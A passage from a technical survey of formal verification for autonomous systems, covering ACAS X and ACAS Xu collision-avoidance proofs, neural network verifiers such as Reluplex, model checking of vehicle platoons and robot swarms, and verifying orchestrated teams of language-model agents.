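where P(s, a, s′) is a transition probability, as in the formula for turn-based games. There the opponent picks whatever is worst for player 1, but this intruder moves by chance. An algorithm starts at the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards one step at a time. With up to 10 million states, this takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current state once a second and looks up the best advisory.

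Because alerts carry a penalty, the best table accepts some risk. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a near collision and 1 for an alert. If the chance of a near collision is 1 per cent without an alert and 0.05 per cent with one, the expected penalties are 10 and 1.5, so the table has an alert. If the chances are 0.05 and 0.01 per cent, the expected penalties are 0.5 and 1.1, so the table has none. The designers wanted this trade-off because pilots come to distrust a system that interrupts them needlessly. A table can therefore be optimal for its formal model and still contain entries that lead to a collision.

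### Which advisories are provably safe

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, looked for such entries. They modelled an encounter as a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions, here the advisories, with continuous motion that follows differential equations. The specification forbids a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The proof assumes that:

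- seen from above, both aircraft fly in straight lines at constant speed
- the intruder climbs or descends at a constant rate
- the pilot begins to comply within a set delay, typically five seconds, and then accelerates vertically at no less than a set rate, typically a quarter of gravity, until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed
- during the delay, the pilot may accelerate up or down within a limit

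The delay and the accelerations are symbols in the proof, so the theorem holds whatever their values.

The simplest case is a head-on encounter in which the pilot responds to a climb advisory at once. Let v be the aircraft's vertical speed relative to the intruder, w the advised speed, and a the minimum acceleration. The slowest climb that still complies reaches height

- vt + at²/2 at time t, until the aircraft reaches speed w
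- wt − (w − v)²/(2a) after that

The pilot may climb faster than this but not more slowly, so every permitted path lies on or above the curve. The advisory is safe if the intruder is more than 100 feet below the curve whenever the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and closing at 800 feet per second when the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute arrives. The slowest permitted climb takes about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, so the advisory is safe if the aircraft start more than about 4,900 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, the required separation increases by 4,000 feet.

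Jeannin and colleagues proved such conditions with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about hybrid systems. The proof covers every pilot response within the limits, so it over-approximates the pilot. Its model of the intruder is a strict simplification.

They then checked a real version of the ACAS X table against the conditions, at all 648 billion combinations of values for which it stores scores. This took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. They counted an entry as a counterexample if its advisory failed the condition but another advisory would have passed. Among the 196 billion states with no earlier advisory in force, they found about 15 billion counterexamples.

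Many of these entries are harmless, because the developers designed ACAS X to start with a mild advisory and strengthen it later if necessary. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived a second condition, "safeable", which an advisory meets if a later one can still prevent the near collision. The advisory failed this condition in 32 million to 899 million states, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. In a further 11 to 14 billion states, no advisory met it.

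In one counterexample to the stricter condition, the pilot's aircraft is 600 feet below an intruder, 20 seconds before their closest approach. It is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and the intruder is descending at 1,500. If nobody reacts, the pilot's aircraft passes about 560 feet above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at once rises only about 70 feet more, while the intruder descends to within about 30 feet of that height. Unless a later advisory corrects the first, following it causes a near collision.

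In a safeable counterexample, no later advisory can correct the first. In one example, the pilot is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 300 feet above is descending at 3,000. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. By the time the pilot can act on a second advisory, it is too late to climb, and even the steepest descent available, 2,500 feet per minute, is too slow to stay clear. A series of climb advisories from the start would have avoided the intruder.

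The theorems about safe regions are proved, but the comparison with the table is only a thorough test. The comparison assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and checks only the stored values, not the ones ACAS X interpolates between them.

### Proving properties of a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version for large unmanned aircraft, can advise turns instead of climbs. Its five horizontal advisories are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. The table for these advisories has scores at 120 million grid points and takes more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen trained neural networks to reproduce the scores in about a thousandth of the space. They used 45 small networks, one for each combination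 of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The training penalized errors more heavily if they could change which advisory had the best score.

The networks did about as well as the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near collision was 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table, a difference of about 21 encounters. But a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, and simulation tests only some of them.

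Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed *Reluplex*, an algorithm that can prove a property for every input in a range. They applied it to an early prototype of the 45 networks, each with 300 hidden nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x). Reluplex gives each node two variables, b for the value before the ReLU and f for the value after it. The sum is a linear equation, and the ReLU splits into two linear cases: b ≥ 0 and f = b (the node is active), or b ≤ 0 and f = 0 (inactive).

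To prove a property, the algorithm searches for an input that violates it. Suppose a tiny network has an input x between −1 and 1 and the output y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1. The algorithm adds the constraint y > 1 and looks for a solution. If only the first node is active, y = x, and if only the second is active, y = −x, neither of which can exceed 1. If both or neither are active, x and y must both be 0. No case allows y > 1, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

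With 300 nodes there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases. Reluplex avoids most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It temporarily allows a node's two variables to be inconsistent, corrects them one pair at a time, and splits a node into cases only if that node needs repeated correction. It also calculates the range of values each node can take. If x in the example lay between 0.2 and 1, the first node would always be active and the second always inactive, so neither would need splitting.

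Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold (lower is better) | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | proved for all |
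| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | proved |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours and 1.5 million case splits. The researchers judged the 35 violations in the second row acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The violation in the last row was a real discrepancy with the original lookup table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

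They also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because running the network on a violating input confirms the violation. To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, they turned 3-SAT into a question about networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold. If p, q and r are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r)) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can compute this for n clauses and add up the results, and the sum reaches n only if the input satisfies every clause. An algorithm that verified all ReLU networks in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which no known algorithm does. This result concerns the worst case, and the 1.5 million splits show that real networks can be far easier.

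### Larger networks, smaller questions

Developers of verification tools now compare them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that eleven teams submitted tools the next year. The ACAS Xu networks are still among the benchmarks. Some of Katz and colleagues' proofs took days, but the competition allows 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property. The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate upper and lower bounds on the network's values, layer by layer. When the bounds are too loose to show whether a property holds, it splits the problem into cases.

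The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. (A benchmark is a task that tools attempt within a time limit, so its size shows what researchers are trying to verify, not what they have proved.)

But the number of parameters is a poor measure of progress, because difficulty also depends on how many inputs the property covers. The VGG16 properties cover changes to particular images, sometimes to a single pixel. When the change is small, most nodes stay either active or inactive throughout, so the verifier has fewer cases to check separately. Another benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognizes an object after a camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The benchmark networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters when the property has to hold in every state of a control system.

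Language models are much further out of reach. They are transformers, a type of network whose operations are harder to bound than ReLUs. The competition's ViT benchmark consists of two image-classifying transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers removed layers and replaced a standard component to make them easier to verify. Another benchmark has image-generating networks of up to 68 million parameters, some of which include transformers, but its properties allow only five inputs to vary, each within a small range. A third benchmark concerns text, including whether a chatbot recognizes "are you a robot?" in different wordings. But the network under test is a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, whose inputs are 30 numbers derived from a language model's representation of the sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model.

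Rounding is a further problem, because many tools reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that it therefore could not guarantee soundness. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the required conditions only to within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and the judges might have to count both as correct. Under the 2026 rules, such a counterexample no longer overrules a proof.

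### From one advisory to a whole flight

The Reluplex proofs are open-loop, meaning that each concerns a single run of a network. Whether two aircraft collide depends on the closed loop, in which each advisory turns the aircraft, changing the next input, and also determines which network runs next. If the networks alternated between "weak left" and "weak right" every second while an intruder was directly ahead, they would satisfy the property in the third row of the table because they never advise "clear of conflict". But the aircraft's heading would never change by more than 1.5 degrees, and it would fly almost straight into the intruder.

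Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop under assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They modified the system to round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running a network, which leaves finitely many inputs. The analysis can therefore run the network on each input without reasoning about its nodes. They divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups and traced each group backwards, second by second, to see whether it could have begun with the aircraft out of range of each other.

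The search found such paths in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft, and the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the turn comes too late. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turn it back toward that path.

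Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a narrower range of conditions. They proved that the system with rounding has no near collisions if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which required checking 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found a near collision when the system used the original networks. The proof applies to the original networks only if engineers add the rounding step to the real system. The proof also checks positions only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot width of the forbidden zone between checks. A full proof would therefore have to cover continuous time, which Bak and Tran say is possible with existing methods.

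For comparison, batches of 1.5 million random simulations contained 17 near collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. Even 150 million simulations of converging aircraft produced no near collision in which the pilot's aircraft flew faster than 343 feet per second, although the backward search had found one at 964 feet per second.

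### A third aircraft, or an intruder that turns

All these formal models contain two aircraft. To handle more, ACAS Xu can score the advisories against each intruder separately and then either add up the scores or use those for the most dangerous intruder. In a single example simulated by Julian and colleagues, ten aircraft all used the networks and none came within 5,564 feet of another. But safety against each intruder separately does not imply safety against all of them together. For example, climbing may be the only safe way to avoid an aircraft below but lead to a collision with one above. Jeannin and colleagues' model has no equivalent of "multi-threat level-off", the ACAS X advisory for several intruders.

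Adding a second intruder to the comparison would cause state explosion. The new aircraft's altitude, vertical speed, distance and relative motion would multiply the 648 billion combinations by about 786 million. At the same speed, the comparison would take the cluster about 17 million years.

The theorem requires the intruder's vertical speed to stay constant, which is a limitation even with only two aircraft. An intruder that accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity for five seconds ends up 100 feet from where the proof assumes it to be, which is the entire vertical margin. This can easily happen when both aircraft carry ACAS X, because the intruder's pilot then receives advisories too. The two systems exchange messages so that one aircraft goes up and the other down, and if both choose the same direction, the one with the higher identification number reverses. This coordination should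 make the encounter safer, but the theorem doesn't apply if the intruder changes its vertical speed to follow an advisory. The theorem therefore describes one agent and a moving obstacle more than two agents. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, later treated encounters as hybrid games, in which different players control different choices.

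No proof could cover every possible intruder because, as Bak and Tran point out, a faster intruder that manoeuvres to cause a collision can succeed. In ATL notation, ⟨⟨own aircraft⟩⟩G¬collision is false if the intruder may do anything. Because of the physics of flight, not a weakness of verification methods, engineers here must either restrict the intruder's behaviour by assumption or attach probabilities to it.

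### Probability in the safety case

The developers of ACAS X based their case for its safety on probabilities. Collisions are too rare to measure by flying the system and counting failures, so they simulated encounters. They replayed radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters that had triggered TCAS alerts, and generated others from statistical models of how aircraft move. By 2008, these models could draw on 427,367 encounters from 134 radar sites (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008). The simulations totalled billions of flight hours, according to *ACAS X*, a page from MGHPCC, a computing centre in Massachusetts.

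The main safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In the 2012 assessment, the ratio was about 0.09 for TCAS and 0.048 for ACAS X, which also gave 40 per cent fewer alerts. By this measure, ACAS X prevents about 95 per cent of near collisions. The estimate accounts for late pilot responses and sensor errors, which Bak and Tran's proof leaves out.

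But the estimate is only as accurate as the encounter model. The developers had not explicitly modelled approaches to parallel runways when they optimized the table, and ACAS X gave 38 per cent more alerts than TCAS in those encounters. The system can also cause collisions that don't show up in a good average, such as the one in which the prototype networks turned an aircraft back into an intruder's path.

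The proofs helped the developers find such cases. Jeannin and colleagues, whose work the FAA sponsored, gave the developers encounters based on their counterexamples to use in stress tests. Simulation had independently revealed the faulty "do not climb" advisory, and the developers were already correcting it.

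## Vehicle platoons and robot swarms

State explosion affects lorry convoys and robot swarms as much as aircraft encounters, and researchers have found two ways to limit it. For a convoy, they check each vehicle's decisions separately and combine the results with a theorem. For a swarm of identical robots, they can sometimes prove that any failure possible in a larger swarm can also occur with only a few robots.

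### Programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores the reasons for its actions in a form that other software can inspect. Its beliefs are the statements it currently records as true, though they may be wrong. Its goals, also called desires, are statements it should make true, and an intention is a goal for which it has already selected a plan. Each plan has a trigger (such as a new belief or goal), a guard that states what the agent must believe for the plan to apply, and a list of actions.

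In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues programmed an adaptive cruise control in this way. Its goal is to reach the speed limit. One plan accelerates the car if the agent believes the gap to the car in front is safe and the driver is pressing neither pedal. Another brakes as soon as the agent no longer believes the gap is safe. The agent's only information is four yes-or-no inputs: whether the gap is safe, whether the car has reached the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating and whether the driver is braking.

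The researchers had their model checker try all 16 combinations of inputs whenever the inputs could change, and follow the program's response to each, instead of modelling the traffic. In one combination, the driver brakes and accelerates at once, which is unlikely, but a faulty sensor could report it. The check proved that the agent accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe, whatever happens on the road.

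The model checker, AJPF, runs the agent's actual code. It builds on Java Pathfinder, a tool that executes a program, returns to each point where the program could have continued differently, and tries the alternatives. This removes the risk that somebody describes the program wrongly in a formal model, but it is slow. The researchers reported these times for software that flies satellites in formation, using an ordinary dual-core laptop:

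| What the check covers | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no thruster can fail | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, one thruster can fail | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, any of three thrusters can fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Leader directing four satellites into a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader directing four satellites from a square into a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

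The specifications differ from row to row. If its repairs work, the satellite with one unreliable thruster eventually believes it is holding its position. The researchers could not prove this for three unreliable thrusters because the search became too large. The result in the third row is weaker: the satellite eventually believes either that it is in position or that a thruster is broken.

The checks also found errors that simulation and laboratory tests had missed. For example, the code had no plan for a report of a broken thruster that arrived after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre.

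Because beliefs can be false, Dennis and colleagues leave the physical side to other tools. For the cruise control, Loos and colleagues had already used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove that cars do not collide if each accelerates only when its gap is safe. Roughly, a gap is safe if the car behind can still stop in time when the car in front brakes as hard as possible. Together, the two proofs rule out a collision if the car measures the gap correctly and responds to its controls as the equations predict. Sensors are never perfectly reliable, so the researchers hope to add probabilistic tools that could calculate the agent's error rate from a sensor's.

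They combine several agents in a similar way. In one example, a search robot looks for people under rubble and a lifting robot frees them. The researchers checked separately that the search robot sends a message when it finds someone, and that the lifting robot acts on any such message until it believes the person is free. A short logical proof then combines the two results, assuming every message arrives. Each check covers only one robot, so it stays small. The proof that the search robot finds the person also assumes that the person stays still. The satellite checks do not cover corrupted messages or malicious agents.

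### A lorry joins a platoon

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, applied this approach to platoons, lines of vehicles in which a professional driver controls the first and software drives the rest. Suppose a lorry wants to join in front of vehicle X:

1. The lorry asks the leader for permission.
2. The leader tells X to open a gap of about 17 metres, and agrees to the request once X has done so.
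3. The lorry's driver changes lane by hand.
4. The lorry's software takes over the speed and moves closer to the vehicle ahead. Once the distance is less than 20 metres, it takes over the steering too.
5. The lorry reports to the leader, which tells X to reduce its gap to about 5 metres.

Mistakes in either decisions or timing could cause a crash. A lorry might start to change lane without permission, or X might open the gap too late. AJPF can check the decisions, but it cannot measure time and is too slow to handle several vehicles at once. Kamali and colleagues therefore used two model checkers.

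AJPF checked the code of one following vehicle against every combination of beliefs and messages it could receive. If the agent never believes that the leader has agreed, it never starts to change lane. If it never believes that the vehicle ahead is close enough, it never switches on automatic steering. These checks took about 12 hours.

For the timing, they replaced each agent's program with a timed automaton, a formal model made of states, transitions and clocks. It keeps the agent's messages and commands but leaves out its beliefs and goals. Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata, then examined a leader and three followers in less than 3 seconds. It proved that a vehicle receives permission to join only after the neighbouring vehicle has made room, and that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. (The paper gives 5 to 15 seconds for adjusting a gap and 15 to 25 for changing lane,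 which would make the total 30 to 70 seconds. The automata presumably use longer durations.)

A theorem joins the two halves. Let V be a formal model of a vehicle and its surroundings, A the agent's code and C the communication link, and let a prime mark a simplified version. For two vehicles, the theorem requires that:

- V₁′, A₁ and C′ together satisfy the specifications about decisions
- V₂′, A₂ and C′ together satisfy them too
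- V₁, A₁′, C, A₂′ and V₂ together satisfy the specifications about timing

The complete system of V₁, A₁, C, A₂ and V₂ then satisfies all of the specifications.

For decisions, the proof relies on over-approximation. V′ and C′ have no clocks, so in them a message that should arrive within three seconds may arrive at any time. Each specification about decisions concerns only one agent's beliefs, so the results for separate vehicles can simply be combined. For timing, the proof assumes that the agents' reasoning takes no time and that A′ sends the same messages and commands as A, so replacing A′ with A does not affect the clocks.

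This last assumption is the weakest, because Kamali and colleagues built the automata by hand. To test whether the automata matched the code, they derived formulas from the automata and checked that the code satisfied them. But if the code can send a message that the automaton does not include, and no formula forbids it, the timing result does not cover the real program. The researchers proposed generating the automata from the code instead of building them by hand.

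The study is still a partial counterexample to the claim that certainty requires unrealistic agents. AJPF checked the same code that drives the vehicles in simulation, and the researchers also tried the system on small outdoor rovers. The simplifications apply to the code's surroundings. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later added reasoning about space.

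A platoon should tolerate a short communication delay and break up after a long one. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues left both procedures out of the code because AJPF could not verify any property with them included. Radio links are often unreliable, so this omission probably matters more than the limit of four vehicles.

### Swarms of unknown size

The designer of a swarm often does not know how many robots it will contain, because some may break down and the owner may buy more. Parameterised verification means checking whether a specification holds for every number of robots. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can do this for all systems. But some systems have a cutoff, a number c such that the result for c robots is also the result for every larger swarm. A model checker then only has to check swarms of up to c robots.

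*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) proves that a cutoff always exists under strict conditions. All robots must run the same program, with finitely many states, and every action must involve either one robot or all of them at once. The cutoff is then the number of different robots that the specification refers to.

In their example, each robot moves along its own track and should stop in the target area, which is positions 2 to 4. Its sensor may be off by one position, and the robot halts at the first reading of 3 or more. It cannot halt before position 2, the first place where the sensor can read 3, and it cannot go past position 4, where the sensor reads at least 3. The requirement to stop in the target area concerns one robot at a time, so the cutoff is 1. Another specification requires that a halted robot can be certain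 that any other robot is in the target area too. This concerns two robots, so the cutoff is 2.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose a swarm of 50 robots violates a specification about robots 1 and 2. If the other 48 are removed from the run, robots 1 and 2 can still violate it, because the others' individual actions had no effect on them and the two can still perform the joint actions. Conversely, any run of two robots can become a run of 50 if the additional robots copy robot 1. They are ready for a joint action whenever robot 1 is, so they never delay the others. The specification must not use the operator "in the next state", because counting steps could reveal how many robots there are.

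Without the theorem, the model checker MCMAS took 18 seconds to check the two-robot specification in a swarm of 30 and 868 seconds in a swarm of 60. With 90 robots, it had not finished after an hour. With the theorem, the check took less than 0.1 seconds and covered every larger swarm. But the theorem works because these robots barely affect one another.

### A robot that never catches up

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, also allowed each robot to interact with a shared environment. This let them model the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm together using short-range radio. A robot is "connected" if enough others are within range, and it follows these rules:

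- While it is connected, it moves straight ahead.
- If it loses its connection, it turns round and moves straight ahead until it is connected again.
- When it regains its connection, it makes a 90-degree turn in a random direction and returns to the first rule.

The specification requires every robot to know that it will be connected again and again, forever.

A cutoff is no longer guaranteed, because the robots influence one another through the environment. The method starts with a counter abstraction, which for this specification follows one robot exactly and records only which states the other robots occupy, not how many are in each. If the specification holds in this abstraction, it holds for every larger swarm. If it fails, the violation may be a false alarm, so the tool looks for a number of real robots that can reproduce everything the abstraction allows. That number is a cutoff, but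 the search may never end because some swarms have none.

The researchers tested the algorithm on a five-by-five grid whose opposite edges join, with a radio range of one square. The abstraction failed the specification, and the tool found a cutoff of 3 after about nine minutes. The specification holds for two robots but fails for three and therefore for every larger swarm.

In the failing run, two robots set off east and one sets off west. The lone robot loses contact, turns round and follows the others at the same speed, always two squares behind. The other two stay in contact with each other, so they never turn back. Adding more robots does not solve the problem, because the extra robots may all set off east too.

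However, that start becomes less likely as the swarm grows. If each of n robots chooses one of four directions at random, the probability that one heads in the opposite direction to all the others is 4n/4ⁿ. This is about 19 per cent for three robots and about 1 in 26,000 for ten. Other starts may also leave a robot behind, so these figures are not the total probability of failure. But they show why a designer might want to know how likely a failure is, as well as whether it is possible.

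Some related questions can always be decided. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* gives a sound and complete procedure for deciding whether a swarm has an emergent property, meaning one that holds once the swarm is large enough. They applied it to Beta, another algorithm for gathering robots.

Even for identical robots, whether a verification problem is decidable can depend on how their movements are timed. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) studies identical robots on a ring of any size. An algorithm can decide whether the robots satisfy a safety property if they all move in step, but if each moves at its own pace, the problem is undecidable except for a particular class of robot programs.

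### Swarms that act at random

Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* extends counter abstraction to robots whose actions have random results. A swarm may contain several types of robot, with any number of each. The model assigns probabilities to the results of an action but not to which robot acts next, so the method calculates the highest probability of failure over all possible ways of making that choice throughout a run.

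The probability of each run in the abstraction is the sum of the probabilities of the real runs it represents. Therefore, if the highest probability of failure in the abstraction is 0.1, the probability of failure is at most 0.1 in every larger swarm. The tool checks the smallest swarms separately. The abstraction may also allow sequences of events that no real swarm could produce, so if its probability of failure is too high, the real swarm may still be safe, and the tool returns no answer.

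In one experiment, any number of transmitters send messages over four channels while any number of jammers interfere. A transmission succeeds with probability 0.8 on a clear channel and 0.3 on a jammed one, and the receiver accepts at most one message per round. The highest probability that at least one of six messages has not arrived is 0.1935 after 25 rounds and 0.0026 after 45. With 14 messages, it is 0.5089 after 45 rounds. This calculation involved about 1.1 million states and took just under five minutes.

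The first figure, 0.1935, equals the probability of fewer than six successes in 25 attempts when each has a 0.3 chance of success. This is the case where there is only one attempt per round and every attempt meets a jammed channel. The guarantee therefore covers jammers that guess the right channel every time, but it assumes that a jammed transmission still succeeds 30 per cent of the time.

Adding robots can also make a failure more likely. In another experiment, robots without sensors stop when a robot with a sensor signals them. They should stop between positions 19 and 21. A sensor can be wrong by up to two positions, with all five readings equally likely, and a robot signals at its first reading of 20 or more. At position 18, each sensor has a 0.2 chance of showing 20, so the probability of a premature signal from n sensors is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. This is 0.2 for one sensor and 0.79 for seven,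 and it approaches 1 as n grows. The abstraction gives a bound of 1. A designer could conclude that the robots should not all obey the first signal they receive.

The size of the abstraction doesn't depend on the number of robots, but it can grow exponentially with the number of states each robot has. If each robot has 20 states, there are about a million possible sets of occupied states, and if each has 100, there are about 10³⁰.

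### Neural networks and language models as members

Robots that run copies of one neural network meet the condition that all members are identical. But a network that receives camera images or exact positions has far too many possible inputs for counter abstraction. Engineers would have to group these inputs into a few categories, much as Bak and Tran rounded the inputs to the ACAS Xu networks.

A team of different language-model agents meets fewer of the conditions. The differences alone don't necessarily prevent a proof, since Lomuscio and Pirovano allow several types of agent. A company with many identical purchasing agents and many identical approving agents could fit their framework. But if every agent has its own prompt and tools, each type has only one agent, and a result about larger numbers of copies doesn't help.

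Communication is a bigger obstacle. Robots in these formal models act alone, with the environment or all together, and they choose from a fixed list of actions. Language-model agents write free text to particular recipients, which keep it in their context. The cutoff proof therefore fails at the step where additional robots copy robot 1 without affecting any others. For example, ten reviewing agents that repeat the same objection may change an approving agent's decision when a single reviewing agent would not. The agents also have far too many possible contexts to treat each one as a state. Some agents can also start new ones during a run, whereas these proofs fix the size of the swarm at the beginning.

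Engineers can restore some of the conditions by leaving the agents' judgement out of the formal model. If modelled agents can take any action their interface permits, those with the same tools are identical even if their prompts differ. The repaired payment step in the purchasing example then remains safe with any number of purchasing agents. But, as with a single approving agent, engineers can't use this model to prove anything that depends on judgement, such as whether adding reviewers makes the team more likely to reject a forged invoice.

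## Teams of language-model agents modelled as state machines

The repaired payment step is safe with any number of purchasing agents because its proof allows them to make any decision. Researchers have generalised this idea to verify teams of language-model agents. They verify the program around the language model and treat the model as a component that may return any output the program accepts.

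### The program around the language model

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program, often called the orchestrator, reads the text, checks whether it contains a valid command, calls the tool or delivers the message, and decides which agent runs next. An engineer can turn this program into a finite formal model in four steps:

1. List the orchestrator's own states, such as "waiting for the approving agent".
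2. For each call to a language model, list the replies the orchestrator accepts, and add one more, "invalid", for everything else.
3. Replace the call with a nondeterministic choice among these replies.
4. Keep the variables that the specification mentions, such as the approved amount, and drop the rest, including the agents' contexts.

In the purchasing system, the orchestrator might accept "approve", "refuse" and "ask a question" from the approving agent. With "invalid", that makes four branches, and they cover every one of the 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ contexts the agent could have. Suppose the purchasing agent can also send emails to suppliers. For the repaired system, a model checker would then give these results:

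| Specification | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Money goes out only if the approved amount equals the amount on the ledger | proved | the payment step compares the two |
| Every order eventually gets a decision | violated | the approving agent may ask questions forever |
| The same, but the orchestrator refuses an order after three replies without a decision | proved, if every call to the language model returns | the orchestrator counts the replies |
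| The approving agent never approves a forged invoice | violated | "approve" is available whatever the invoice looks like |
| The purchasing agent never tells a supplier the budget | violated | an email may contain any text |

A result of "violated" can again be a false alarm, since the real approving agent may recognize every forgery. An engineer could make the last specification provable by replacing the emails with a form that accepts only an order number, but the purchasing agent could then no longer haggle over prices.

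Extra branches in the formal model make a proof of a safety property cover more possible behaviours, but they can hide a deadlock, a state in which no agent can do anything more. An agent that may either reply or keep waiting always has a step available in the model, so the model checker reports no deadlock. But a real agent may keep waiting for a message that no one will send. To prove that work gets done, the engineer has to assume at least that the language model eventually picks a useful branch.

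Standard protocols for agents have a similar limit. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and delegate work to one another through Agent2Agent (A2A). Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, note that these protocols specify how messages travel but do not ensure that a negotiated deal is good. They tested two language models in an auction whose rules make it best for each agent to bid what the item is worth to it. One model did so in all 30 trials and the other in only one, although its bids were usually close to that value. The item still went to the bidder who valued it most every time, but the theorem that guarantees this outcome assumes truthful bids, so it does not apply to an agent that may bid anything.

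### Checking every path through a workflow

Developers often write a team's workflow as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a call to a language model, a tool call or a person's approval, and each edge is a permitted move to another step. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from programs written with four popular frameworks and checks every path through it. To check that a person approves every payment, for example, the tool deletes all the human steps and searches from the start. If it can still reach a payment step, some path avoids approval, and the tool prints that path.

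The tool also checks rules about the order of events. It turns each rule into an automaton, a small machine that reads events one by one and enters a "violated" state when they break the rule. It then searches all reachable combinations of a node and an automaton state. The largest search among the test workflows covered 24 combinations of 12 nodes and two automaton states.

The search follows every edge, so it finds every violation that the graph contains. It can also raise false alarms, because some of those edges are ones a language model would never choose. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They wrote 18 test workflows with 5 to 12 nodes and deliberately included typical mistakes. The tool found structural defects in five workflows, such as a draft email that no later step sends, and found that ten had no human approval. These rates describe the test set and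 not real deployments. The structural checks are fast even on large graphs, taking about a tenth of a second on artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes.

The graph shows the order of the steps but not the data passed between them. Suppose a person replaces the approving agent in the original purchasing system. Every path to payment then goes through a human step, including the path on which the amount changes after approval. The system would pass the check but could still pay 900 dollars when the person had approved only 100.

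The result also depends on whether the tool reads the graph correctly. For one framework, LangGraph, the tool classifies a step as human if its name contains the word "human". It would mistake a human step called "manager_approval" for a language-model call, which only causes a false alarm. But it would presumably classify a language-model step called "humanize_reply" as human approval, and could then miss a real gap.

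### One recorded run or every possible run

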